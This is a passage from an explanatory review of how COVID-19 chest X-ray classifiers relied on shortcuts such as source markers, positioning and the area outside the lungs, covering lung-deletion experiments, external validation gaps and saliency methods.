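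In these tests, the pneumonia images and the controls came from the same collection, so the network could not have succeeded by recognising each image's collection. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues suggest that a hospital may send patients it strongly suspects of having pneumonia to a different department with different X-ray equipment, which would make the equipment a clue to the diagnosis. Their expectation that performance on an unbiased dataset should fall to 0.5 is somewhat strict, because sick patients may also look different outside the lungs, for instance in their posture.

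They then built a COVID-19 dataset the way many early studies had, by combining 424 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with the 4,878 control images from CheXpert. Removing the lungs had no notable effect on performance, and adding background to isolated lungs did not improve it. They took this to mean that the bias is present throughout the image.

They got a similar result without any COVID-19 images, by adding 3,886 RSNA pneumonia images to CheXpert to give it equal numbers of cases and controls. Balancing the classes, normally good practice, introduced source confounding here because about 80% of the pneumonia images came from RSNA and none of the controls did.

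### Four diagnoses at one hospital group

Classifiers may well have worked without the lungs in COVIDx and the combined datasets because those datasets mix images from different collections. But in *MultiCOVID*, Hardy-Werbin, Maiques and colleagues (2023) took all their images from one hospital group in Barcelona. They wanted to build a classifier that used X-rays and blood tests to distinguish COVID-19, heart failure, other pneumonias and healthy controls. They first trained three image classifiers, one on whole radiographs, one on the lungs alone and one on everything except the lungs. All three had accuracies between 67% and 74%.

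Of the 8,578 samples, 5,909 were controls. If the test images had the same mix, a classifier that labelled every image a control would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing evenly among the four classes. The overall accuracies therefore show little about how well any of the three classifiers could recognise COVID-19, and the similarity of those accuracies is weak evidence that the background was as informative as the lungs.

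The four groups of patients were not comparable, even though they came from one hospital group. The COVID-19 images dated from March to May 2020, the heart failure images from 2012 to 2019, and the controls from 2017 to 2019. The controls were people having routine checks before an operation. The heart failure patients were 83 years old on average, about 20 years older than the controls. A network could detect any of these differences outside the lungs, through changes in equipment or signs of age in the skeleton.

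Hardy-Werbin and colleagues were also worried about oxygen tubes and intravenous lines, which sick patients are more likely to have. They considered some features outside the lungs informative, such as an enlarged heart, which is a sign of heart failure, but they decided to train the final classifier on the lungs alone.

### Does the hole give the disease away?

All these experiments are open to the objection that a hole cut along the edge of the lungs still reveals their size and shape. If disease changes that outline, the network could be detecting the disease from images meant to contain no sign of it.

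This could happen in two ways. Patients who are short of breath may not be able to breathe in deeply for the X-ray, so their lungs appear smaller. The segmentation network may also make more mistakes on diseased lungs, a possibility Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues raised themselves, because pneumonia blurs the border of the lungs. For example, U-Net may mistake a dense white patch at the base of one lung for tissue outside the lung and leave it out of the mask. The hole then doesn't cover the diseased area, so its shape changes and the patch stays visible in the image.

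Researchers have studied the general problem in tests of saliency methods, which rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. In one such test, known as remove-and-retrain, researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels and train a new network on what remains. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the deleted area alone can reveal the class. Its argument rests on mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and X′ the masked image, then

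I(C; X′) = I(C; X′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′)

The left side is all the information the masked image contains about the class. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the researchers want to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known. When the hole is plain black, its outline is usually easy to see in the image, so the last term is close to zero and nearly all the information in the outline counts towards the network's score.

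*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same problem, in which a classifier retrained on masked images can learn to predict the class from the mask. The risk is probably greater in tests of saliency methods, where the mask marks the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision and so depends directly on the class. A lung mask depends mainly on the patient's anatomy, but it could still help a classifier predict the class, and the uneven quality of Sadre's masks might make this possible. If the classifier used the mask to identify the source of the image rather than the disease, it would still be relying on a shortcut, and the accuracy claims would remain unsupported.

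Sadre and colleagues included the boxes to deal with this objection. A box hides the curve of the lung's edge and usually covers any patch that U-Net missed in the middle of a lung. With boxes instead of the fitted hole, each network classified 5 to 17 fewer of the 300 test images correctly, a drop of about 2 to 6 percentage points. Losing the outline may explain some of that drop, but the boxes also hid tissue around the lungs that could have been useful. Even if losing the outline explains all of it, the networks were still right 82% to 90% of the time without it.

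Boxes can still leave part of a lung uncovered, because their height and width depend on the mask. If U-Net misses the whole base of a lung, the box may stop too high and leave any disease there visible.

Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues also replaced the fitted masks with rectangles the size of the lungs and found no significant difference in the results. Evening out the contrast with the histogram method that Maguolo and Nanni had used did not change the results either. This second control tests whether the classifier relied on overall contrast, not whether it relied on the shape of the hole. They report both controls only for PadChest, not for the COVID-19 mixture or for RSNA, where segmentation was hardest.

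Maguolo and Nanni's black square could not reveal the outline of a patient's lungs, because its size did not depend on them. Networks did well with both the square and the fitted masks, so neither lung left visible nor the shape of the hole convincingly explains all the results.

*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for conditions other than COVID-19. It used the same five versions of each image as Sadre and trained networks on PadChest to recognise five conditions. With the lungs boxed out, the AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. A simple statistical model using only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray projection had an AUC of 0.60, so the network must have used background information beyond those three facts.

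Sourget and colleagues also showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, he found 2 of the 35 cases of the conditions they were studying. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask had removed only the lungs. If recognisable signs of disease had remained outside the removed area, he should have found more. The comparison is limited because he was one reader with no clinical information, and he also had difficulty with the unmasked images. A network might also detect signs that no doctor would notice.

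Training a network on the masks alone, as white shapes on a black background, would test the objection more directly. If the network could barely distinguish COVID-19 images from others, the outline could not explain an accuracy of 90%. If it did well, researchers would need to find out whether the outlines differed because of disease or because the images came from different sources.

### What a retrained network can reveal

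Even if the boxes hid every trace of disease, the results would show only that COVIDx contained a shortcut strong enough to support an accuracy of about 90%. A classifier trained on whole images might not have used it.

As in the earlier example with square and round markers, retraining produced a new classifier each time. The ResNet-50 that scored 0.927 was trained on images without lungs, so what it learned does not show what the network trained on whole images learned.

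With three classes of equal size, ResNet-50 scored about 60 percentage points above guessing on whole images, 58 with only the lungs and 59 with everything except the lungs. The last two figures add up to 117, so they can't be separate contributions to the whole-image score. The lungs and the background must contain overlapping information about the label, and either alone was nearly enough to match that score. The whole-image network could have reached 0.933 using mainly the lungs, mainly the background or a mixture.

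If accuracy stays high after researchers delete some pixels and retrain, the deleted pixels may have been irrelevant, or the first network may have relied on them and the new one found the same information elsewhere. The researchers who introduced remove-and-retrain tests recognised the second possibility, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes, but had not seen it occur in practice. COVIDx looks very much like a case of it.

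A high score with isolated lungs does not prove that a network has found disease there either, because the lung area can also carry traces of the image's source. The scores of 0.917 for the lungs and 0.927 for the background show only that both regions predict the label.

Sadre and colleagues wrote only that information outside the lungs "may be contributing" to the results on unmodified images. They had no access to the process that produced the original COVID-Net, so their experiment could not determine what Wang and Wong's network had learned. Testing that would require keeping a trained classifier fixed and changing only its input image.

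The retraining results provide the kind of lung-free baseline that Maguolo and Nanni asked for. With the lungs removed, the two COVID-Net designs reached 90% and 91% accuracy on a later release of COVIDx, close to the 93.3% that Wang and Wong reported for whole images.

The input to most published classifiers included the background around the lungs. *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan*, a review of the 100 most cited papers on the subject, found that only 25 separated out the lungs before classification. The other 75 skipped this step without explanation.

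## Loss of performance on X-rays from other hospitals

A classifier can be tested, without retraining, on X-rays of patients from another hospital. If it has learned what COVID-19 does to the lungs, it should still work there, because the haze the disease causes looks much the same everywhere. It should do worse if it has learned the markers or image processing of its training collections. The difference between its scores on X-rays from the training sources (internal) and from the other hospital (external) is called the generalization gap.

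DeGrave and colleagues based much of their argument on the drop in performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The figures below come from the 2020 preprint of their study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021.

### Two datasets that test each other

DeGrave and colleagues built a representative classifier from published directions, varied it, and audited hundreds of versions, but did not test the published classifiers. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that researchers tend to share directions for building their models rather than the trained models. Training also involves chance, so the same directions can produce many different models. The group's results apply to this way of building a classifier, and only indirectly to any one published network.

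DeGrave and colleagues mainly used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with direct connections between all its layers. Some of the criticised studies had also used it. They started from a version trained on everyday photographs and gave it 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other chest findings, because earlier work had found that learning several tasks at once helps. They trained it five times with different random splits of the images, keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of each split.

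Dataset I had the usual design for 2020. Nearly all its negatives were 112,120 images from ChestX-ray14, a later release of the NIH collection, all from one hospital in the United States. The Cohen collection, which by then had 408 usable images, supplied the 312 COVID-19 positives and the other 96 negatives. A network that only recognised which collection an image came from would classify those 96 as COVID-19, but they made up fewer than one in a thousand of the negatives, too few to affect the AUC.

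Dataset II was meant to be fairer because its positive and negative X-rays both came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by the same research team. The 96,270 negatives came from PadChest and the 1,596 positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+. However, PadChest comes from a single hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and the two cover different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II had an average AUC of 0.995 on held-out images from Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I. The AUCs on the other dataset varied more between runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05.

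The researchers had expected Dataset II to offer fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it lost more performance on X-rays from other hospitals than those trained on Dataset I. All of Dataset II's positive X-rays came from one collection and all its negatives from another. Although both collections came from the same region, the differences between them were apparently enough for the networks to use as shortcuts.

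This arrangement also prevents a standard remedy, unsupervised domain adaptation, from working. The method trains a network so that its internal features do not indicate which source an image came from. When source and diagnosis coincide, removing information about the source also removes the information needed to classify the image.

### What "half the performance" means

DeGrave and colleagues wrote that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on the new dataset. A news article from their department (Allen School, 2021) described this as accuracy "reduced by half", which is a different claim that the figures do not support.

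Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 reflects skill. For the networks trained on Dataset I, that part fell from 0.492 to 0.26, or 53% of its original value. For those trained on Dataset II, it fell from 0.495 to 0.20, or 40%. The AUC itself fell by 23% and 30%, respectively.

The drop in AUC from 0.992 to 0.76 means that, in every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative image, the network ranks the negative image higher in 240 pairs, up from 8.

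"Half the performance" is therefore a measurement on one scale, not the share of images that the network classified by shortcuts. An external score can also understate how much a network has learned about the lungs. In the earlier example with square and round markers, the classifier that used both marker and haze lost three quarters of its AUC above guessing at the new hospital, although it had learned the haze just as well as the haze-only classifier, which lost nothing. The markers were uninformative at the new hospital and obscured part of the haze signal in the classifier's output.

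### A score below chance

Few earlier studies had looked for such a gap. Of the fifteen that Ben Ahmed and colleagues tabulated, only one tested its network on X-rays from a source not used in training. It reported a specificity of 40%, meaning that the network wrongly identified six in ten patients without COVID-19 as having it.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues first tried to remove the known problems. They avoided images cropped from PDFs, left out children, and cropped every radiograph to a box around the lungs, which removed most markers and corner text. Their COVID-19 images came from Spain, Germany and Arkansas, and for each patient they chose the session with a positive laboratory test and the most severe disease. The negative images were all of pneumonia cases from before the pandemic and came from the NIH collection, CheXpert and PadChest.

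A ResNet50 trained on a mixture of all these sources had an AUC of 0.997. The researchers distrusted this result, so they trained new networks with each class drawn from a single source and tested them on X-rays from sources not used in training.

| Study | Source of positives | Source of negatives | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | Cohen collection | NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
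| DeGrave and colleagues | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | PadChest | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Hannover, Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | PadChest | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score in the third row is based on only 10 COVID-19 and 20 pneumonia images. The 0.38 beside it is much more reliable because it is based on 287 COVID-19 and 660 pneumonia images from the unseen sources. With that many images, random guessing would rarely score more than 0.04 away from 0.5.

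An AUC of 0.38 is worse than chance, which would give 0.5. If the network had learned a weak or unreliable sign of COVID-19, its AUC would fall towards 0.5 on new images, because its ranking would become random once the sign stopped working. To score well below 0.5, the network must be responding to a feature that does differ between the new positives and negatives, but associating it with the wrong class.

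A source cue can easily make a classifier rank pneumonia above COVID-19. For example, if the Hannover images are sharper than the NIH images, the network may learn to associate sharpness with COVID-19. It will then rank the CheXpert pneumonias above the Spanish COVID-19 cases if the CheXpert images happen to be sharper. Sharpness is only an illustration, since nobody has identified the actual cue, but the errors fit this pattern. Before Ben Ahmed and colleagues adapted one of their models to CheXpert and the Spanish collection, it labelled 88% of the CheXpert pneumonias as COVID-19, but only 51% of the Spanish COVID-19 images. Maguolo and Nanni's classifier, which had an AUC of 0.36 on children's X-rays, similarly labelled nearly all unfamiliar images as COVID-19.

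A network that relied on real signs of disease could also produce a reversal. If it had learned that more haze means COVID-19, and the unseen pneumonias were much worse than the unseen COVID-19 cases, it would rank the two groups backwards. That is less likely here because Ben Ahmed and colleagues had picked each patient's most severe COVID-19 session. This explanation also would not account for the perfect separation on the familiar sources.

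Adapting the model with 80 Spanish COVID-19 images and 80 CheXpert pneumonia images raised its accuracy on those collections to 98% and 94%. Ben Ahmed and colleagues hoped this had taught it to ignore differences between sources. But each class in the new training images again came from a single source, so the model may only have learned to tell those two sources apart. A saliency method did not establish which had happened.

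The fourth row of the table nearly replicates DeGrave's Dataset II, but with a different network, cropped images and only pneumonia patients as negatives. The AUC fell to 0.63 but stayed above 0.5, which Ben Ahmed and colleagues took as a hint that the network had learned some real signs of disease.

### When positives and negatives come from the same hospitals

Hospital databases later let researchers train models on positive and negative X-rays from the same places. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published model designs on images from 25 hospital centres in the United Kingdom. The training data contained 8,337 positive and 12,178 negative images. An image was labelled positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test between 14 days before and 28 days after the X-ray,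 whether or not the lungs looked diseased.

They then tested the networks on unseen images from the same database, on 11,204 images from Leeds, which they had excluded from training, and on 852 images from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The table shows the AUCs of the best and worst designs and of Wang and Wong's COVID-Net.

| Design | UK database (internal) | Leeds | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (best) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
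| COVID-Net | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Residual attention network (worst) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Performance no longer differed between the UK database and Leeds, but the internal scores were also much lower. The best internal AUC was 0.75, about what DeGrave's networks scored on external data. This is what one would expect if the earlier networks had reached 0.99 mostly by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. The UK data also contained a shortcut. Harkness and colleagues automatically counted X-rays from before 2019 as negative, so a network that could detect an image's age would have had an advantage. Even so, no design scored above 0.75.

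Harkness and colleagues describe the performance in Leeds as comparable to that of radiologists, but they took the radiologists' figures from other studies with other patients. The comparison also depends on the measure. The best networks had a higher AUC than the 0.71 radiologists achieved in one study, but the highest accuracy in Leeds was 75%, and labelling every image negative would have been 84% accurate. About a third of the Leeds patients Xception labelled positive had COVID-19.

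Xception's sensitivity fell from 65% to 30% on the Granada images, a much steeper drop than its AUC would lead one to expect. Its scores must have shifted downwards, so fewer patients passed the fixed 50% cut-off, although it still ranked patients fairly well. The Granada images differed in several ways: the hospital's researchers had selected and cropped them by hand, all were PA images, and 76 of the 426 positive ones showed no visible disease. A network that had learned to associate AP images with COVID-19 would give lower scores to an all-PA collection, but so would one that detected severe pneumonia. Harkness and colleagues warn that the two countries' labels are not equivalent, and report that the networks routinely failed on cases that radiologists had graded as mild.

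### Other reasons for a gap

A generalization gap shows that something the network relied on did not carry over. Calling that something a shortcut is a further step.

DeGrave and colleagues first considered whether the loss came from excess capacity, since a network that can represent very complex patterns may pick up quirks that a simpler model would miss. This would explain why networks learn shortcuts rather than rule shortcuts out, but it would suggest an easy fix, a simpler model. They trained AlexNet, a simpler network, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and has no layers of its own. Its features were 1,024 numbers from a network trained only on everyday photographs.

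The simpler models had internal AUCs between 0.75 and 0.93 and external AUCs between 0.49 and 0.70. Even the smallest drop, from 0.75 to 0.57, removed over 70% of that model's performance above guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A DenseNet-121 with a single output for COVID-19 did no better than the original. Janizek told Physics World that the choice of architecture had a limited impact, while changing the data had a sizeable one. These checks do not refute the earlier research on capacity, which used a training method that gives some images extra weight.

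A more serious alternative explanation is that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Most positive X-rays in Dataset I probably showed visible disease, while those in Dataset II only had to come from patients with a positive laboratory test. Even a classifier that had learned to detect COVID-19 pneumonia would then do worse on Dataset II.

A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose a classifier detects visible disease with an AUC of 0.992 at every hospital. Suppose also that 69% of the positives at the new hospital have visible disease, the sensitivity of a first X-ray cited earlier, and that the classifier ranks the other 31% at random against the negatives. Its AUC there would be

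0.69 × 0.992 + 0.31 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

The observed figure was 0.76. On these assumptions, the change of label would produce about two thirds of the drop for networks trained on Dataset I, even if they used no shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues tested this alternative, but in the opposite direction. They relabelled the Spanish images so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted definite or possible signs of COVID-19, and trained new networks on Dataset II. The internal AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.973, and the external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74. If the mismatch in labels had caused the gap, matching the labels should have closed most of it, but the rise in external AUC was smaller than the variation between runs.

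For networks trained on Dataset II, shortcuts are therefore the better explanation. Their original internal AUC of 0.995 also supports this. If about a third of the infected patients had clear lungs, even a perfect detector of lung disease would have reached only about 0.85 on Dataset II, so the networks must have used either signs in the lungs that radiologists miss or something else. Removing the positives without visible disease should also have made the task easier for a network that relies on signs of lung disease, but the internal AUC fell slightly, perhaps because fewer positives remained for training.

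The relabelling does not control for the severity of disease. One radiologist-confirmed case may show a faint haze at the edge of a lung, while another shows both lungs white. The choice of negatives also matters, because COVID-19 is easier to tell from healthy lungs than from other pneumonias. In the Leeds data of Harkness and colleagues, Xception's AUC was 0.78 overall and 0.88 in a subset of patients without any other pneumonia, with the same classifier and hospital. This difference of 0.10 is smaller than the gaps of 0.23 and 0.30 that DeGrave found, but it is large enough to account for a good part of them.

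Researchers can separate these causes by deliberately creating a shortcut in the training data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), using X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one large hospital. They skewed the training images so that patients with heart failure were disproportionately over 63. When they tested the network on a group of patients without that skew, it diagnosed heart failure with an AUC of 0.66.

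They compared this with a network that first learned to recognise pneumonia from unskewed data. They then froze all its layers except the last and trained that layer on the same skewed heart failure task. This second network's AUC was 0.84. The hospital and the definition of heart failure were the same for both networks, so neither can explain the difference. The confidence intervals overlap (0.54 to 0.77 for the first network and 0.73 to 0.92 for the second), but the result suggests that a shortcut alone can reduce a network's performance by about as much as DeGrave's networks lost.

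Haynes ties the gap in COVID-19 classifiers more directly to the area outside the lungs. Networks pre-trained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on small COVID-19 datasets generalised poorly. Networks pre-trained on other chest X-rays had a significantly smaller drop in performance. An occlusion test, which covers parts of the image, showed that they also depended less on regions outside the lungs. Both improvements would be expected if shortcuts caused the gap, although they could have separate causes.

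External tests cannot name the shortcut, which is why DeGrave and colleagues went on to examine saliency maps and to swap markers between images.

### Shortcuts that travel between hospitals

A small drop in performance on X-rays from another hospital would not have shown that the classifiers relied on lung pathology. A shortcut that works at both hospitals would keep the external score high even if the network used no information from the lungs.

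A shortcut works at another hospital only if the network can detect the cue in the new images and the cue is also associated with COVID-19 there. DeGrave and colleagues tested the first condition by training networks to predict a patient's sex and the projection of the image. When tested on the dataset they were not trained on, the networks all had AUCs of at least 0.949. Jabbour and colleagues likewise found that networks could identify sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96 and age with an AUC above 0.90.

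The cues may correlate with COVID-19 differently in different collections of X-rays. The table shows the composition of the four collections that DeGrave used.

| | NIH (negatives) | Cohen collection (mostly positives) | PadChest (negatives) | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| AP images | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

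Only sex differs in the same direction in both datasets, with a higher proportion of men in the COVID-19 collections, but it is a weak cue. A classifier that used only a yes-or-no feature would have an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the feature's shares in the two groups. For sex, that difference is 7.7 percentage points in both datasets, which gives an AUC of about 0.54.

In the Spanish data, projection alone would predict COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.77. On Dataset I, where the association is reversed, the same rule would score 0.43. The association with age is also reversed. Relying on these two cues would therefore lower the external score in DeGrave's experiment, although both could remain predictive across hospitals that X-ray their sickest patients in bed.

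DeGrave and colleagues point to patient positioning as another shortcut that works across datasets. When they averaged the images in each collection, they saw similar positioning differences between the positive and negative collections in both datasets. They did not measure how much of the external AUC this could explain.

They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19 in the lungs, because about half of the performance vanished on new data and shortcuts that also work at other hospitals must account for some of what remained. The conclusion is plausible, but it is an estimate. It attributes the whole loss to shortcuts, although changes in labels and patients probably contributed. It also assumes that performance can be divided neatly between shortcuts and signs of disease, which was not true in the marker example.

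Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained one network with COVID-19 images from Spain and another with COVID-19 images from Germany. The first recognised 88% of the cases from Arkansas, and the second recognised 68%. The researchers suggest that a feature identifying the source of the Spanish images may also have been present in the Arkansas images, which would have let the first network use the same shortcut on both. However, the Arkansas collection has no negative patients, so a network that labelled every image COVID-19 would have scored 100% on it.

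A shortcut that also works at other hospitals can be useful. Jabbour and colleagues note that older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia, so a network that picks up age may predict it better at every hospital. But DeGrave told the Allen School that a doctor expects a finding from an X-ray to reflect disease in the image. A doctor who already knows that the patient is 80 could count the patient's age twice, once directly and once through the network's prediction.

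Some classifiers still score well on X-rays from other hospitals. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on public images, including the Cohen, NIH and RSNA collections, to sort X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. Its accuracy was 96.8% on 847 public images and 93.7% on 320 images, none of them used in training, from Adan Hospital in Kuwait and its affiliated health centres.

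The apparent gap is three percentage points for a network built from the same kind of data as the classifiers of 2020. The network detected 84 of the 89 COVID-19 cases in Kuwait and confused COVID-19 with other viral pneumonia only seven times. But Masoomi and colleagues write that chest X-rays typically cannot show which virus is responsible, and that apparent differences may come from how researchers select patients. They had narrowed about 1,000 images to 320 and excluded uncertain diagnoses. Some of the viral pneumonia labels also relied partly on the X-rays.

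The researchers did not test for shortcuts, for example by covering the markers or the area outside the lungs, and did not report results separately for AP and PA images or for portable and fixed machines. If the sicker patients in Kuwait more often had portable X-rays, as in many hospitals, a network could have learned that cue from the public data and used it on the Kuwait images too.

The Brier score that Masoomi and colleagues report for the public images is also too low to fit their count of missed cases. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. The network missed 16 COVID-19 cases. In each, it must have given COVID-19 a probability of at most 50%, because it chose another class, so each miss adds at least 0.25 to the total. Averaged over 847 images, the score must be at least 0.0047, but the reported score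 is 0.0008. The accuracy figures may still be correct, but this discrepancy is a reason to wait for an independent test before relying on them.

### Use in hospitals

The classifiers of 2020 seem to have diagnosed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School in June 2021 that complete information about their deployment was unavailable, but it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests, and he thought fear of liability made hospitals unlikely to rely on a relatively untested system. The known exception is COVID-Net, since there was evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed it, though it was unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

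## Which parts of the image saliency maps highlighted

Researchers made saliency maps to find out which cues a classifier had relied on. These maps colour a radiograph according to how much each pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output. Unlike the experiments with deleted lungs, this method involves no retraining, so the map describes the original classifier.

DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which gives every pixel its own value. Several other groups used Grad-CAM, which gives a coarser heat map.

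### Expected gradients

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. This map can fail to highlight a feature that affects the score. Suppose the score rises by 4 as a marker goes from absent (0) to half its usual brightness (0.5), and then levels off. In an image where the marker has its usual brightness (1), a slight change in brightness doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the marker added 4 to the score.

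Expected gradients avoids this problem by comparing the image with a set of reference images:

1. Pick a reference image x′ at random.
2. Blend it with the image x in a random proportion α, where 0 is all reference and 1 is all image.
3. Compute the gradient of the output f at this blend for each pixel i.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the pixel's value in the image and in the reference.
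5. Repeat many times and take the average.

As a formula, the value for pixel i, called its attribution, is

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E stands for the average over references and proportions. In the example of the marker, the gradient is 8 for the first half of the path from 0 to 1 and zero for the second half. The average is 4, which is what the marker added. An older method, integrated gradients, does the same with a single reference.

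The pixel attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the reference images. A pixel that cannot affect the output has an attribution of zero.

Here is a full calculation with invented numbers, for a classifier with two inputs and the score 4 × marker + 1 × opacity:

| Feature | Value in the image | Average value in the references | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
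| Marker | 1 | 0 | 4 × (1 − 0) = 4 |
| Opacity | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2 |

The image scores 4.6 and the references average 0.4. The two attributions add up to the difference of 4.2, and the marker accounts for 95% of it. The calculation is this short because the gradients are the same everywhere. In a neural network they change along the path, so the program has to sample many blends.

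The result depends on the reference images. If they all had the marker, the marker's attribution would be zero, although the classifier would still give it a weight of 4. DeGrave and colleagues took their references from the COVID-19-negative training images, so their maps show how an image differs from a typical negative. A cue that all the negatives share would stay uncoloured in a negative image, while in a positive image the map might colour an empty corner because the negatives have a marker there. For several radiographs, they also tried references from the other dataset and got similar maps.

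### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of small grids called activation maps. Each grid records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. To measure how strongly the score for a class responds to each grid, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the grid. It then multiplies each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the radiograph.

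For example, suppose two patterns have weights of 2 and −1. In a cell at the corner of the image, their activations are 3 and 1, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. In a cell over the lung, their activations are 1 and 4, which gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the heat map colours only the corner.

The grids are coarse. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 ends in grids of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. On a radiograph 42 centimetres wide, a cell is 6 centimetres across, large enough to hold both a marker and the edge of a lung. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image blurs the boundaries further.

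### Markers, corners and the diaphragm

DeGrave and colleagues show three radiographs with their saliency maps. In the COVID-19-negative radiograph, the map highlights parts of the lungs and the laterality marker. In one positive radiograph, the strongest colours are in the bottom corners of the image, outside the lungs. In the other, the map highlights only the diaphragm.

The saliency maps frequently highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in the Cohen collection, where many images came from figures in publications. Other highlighted areas were the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the shoulders and the outline of the heart.

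Radiologists do not routinely examine these areas for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think the highlighting reflects differences in positioning and projection. The heart outline fits this explanation because it is larger in AP images. The shoulders also fit, because they tended to sit at the upper border of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. The maps highlighted the shoulders only in the positive images. The researchers suspected that the network relied on the presence of shoulders in the upper corners, and later tested this by editing images.

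The markers and arrows are the strongest evidence in these maps, because a printed letter cannot be a sign of pneumonia. Highlighting at the diaphragm is more ambiguous. The diaphragm borders the lower zones of the lungs, where COVID-19 haze is common, and part of each lung extends behind and below its dome. The map for a network that had learned to detect haze at the base of the lungs could therefore show some colour there.

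The maps also sometimes highlighted the lung fields, and DeGrave and colleagues accept that their networks may have used real signs of COVID-19.

Because a few striking images could misrepresent how often the maps highlighted markers, the researchers drew 100 random radiographs from each dataset and sorted them by hand into those with a highlighted marker, those with a marker that was not highlighted and those without a marker. They also published 60 maps, 15 from each of the four collections. They cite five maps from NIH, four from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and three each from PadChest and the Cohen collection as examples of highlighted text or markers. Highlighted markers therefore appeared in both datasets and not only in COVID-19 images.

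### Measuring how much falls outside the lungs

Sorting maps by eye takes time and leaves room for judgement. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues proposed a number instead. They called a pixel activated if its value in the Grad-CAM map was above 90% of the maximum, and used a lung mask to count the activated pixels inside the lungs (R, for right) and outside them (W, for wrong). Their measure is the share that falls outside:

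false discovery rate = W / (W + R)

If 200 pixels are activated and 150 of them lie outside the lungs, the rate is 0.75. Lower is better.

They computed the measure for networks trained to detect pneumonia in PadChest, RSNA and CheXpert, not for COVID-19 classifiers. The networks had high AUCs, but their saliency maps often highlighted areas without lung tissue. This made them suspicious, so they ran the experiments in which they gradually deleted the lungs. They report that the measure agreed with the results of those experiments.

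The rate has to be compared with a baseline, because the lungs fill only part of a radiograph. If they cover 30% of the image, activated pixels scattered at random would fall outside them at a rate of 0.70, so a rate of 0.75 would be little evidence of where the network focused. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) correct for this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* by measuring how concentrated a map is in a region of the chest, relative to the region's area.

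The 90% threshold also discards most of the map. One very bright spot in a corner can produce a rate of 1, even if all of both lungs is moderately bright. Because the threshold is set relative to each map's maximum, every map has some activated pixels, including the maps of healthy patients. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues thought those maps should show little activation. They also note that some findings lie at the border of the lungs. Activation that spills over the edge then counts as wrong, which would matter for COVID-19.

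### Maps from other COVID-19 classifiers

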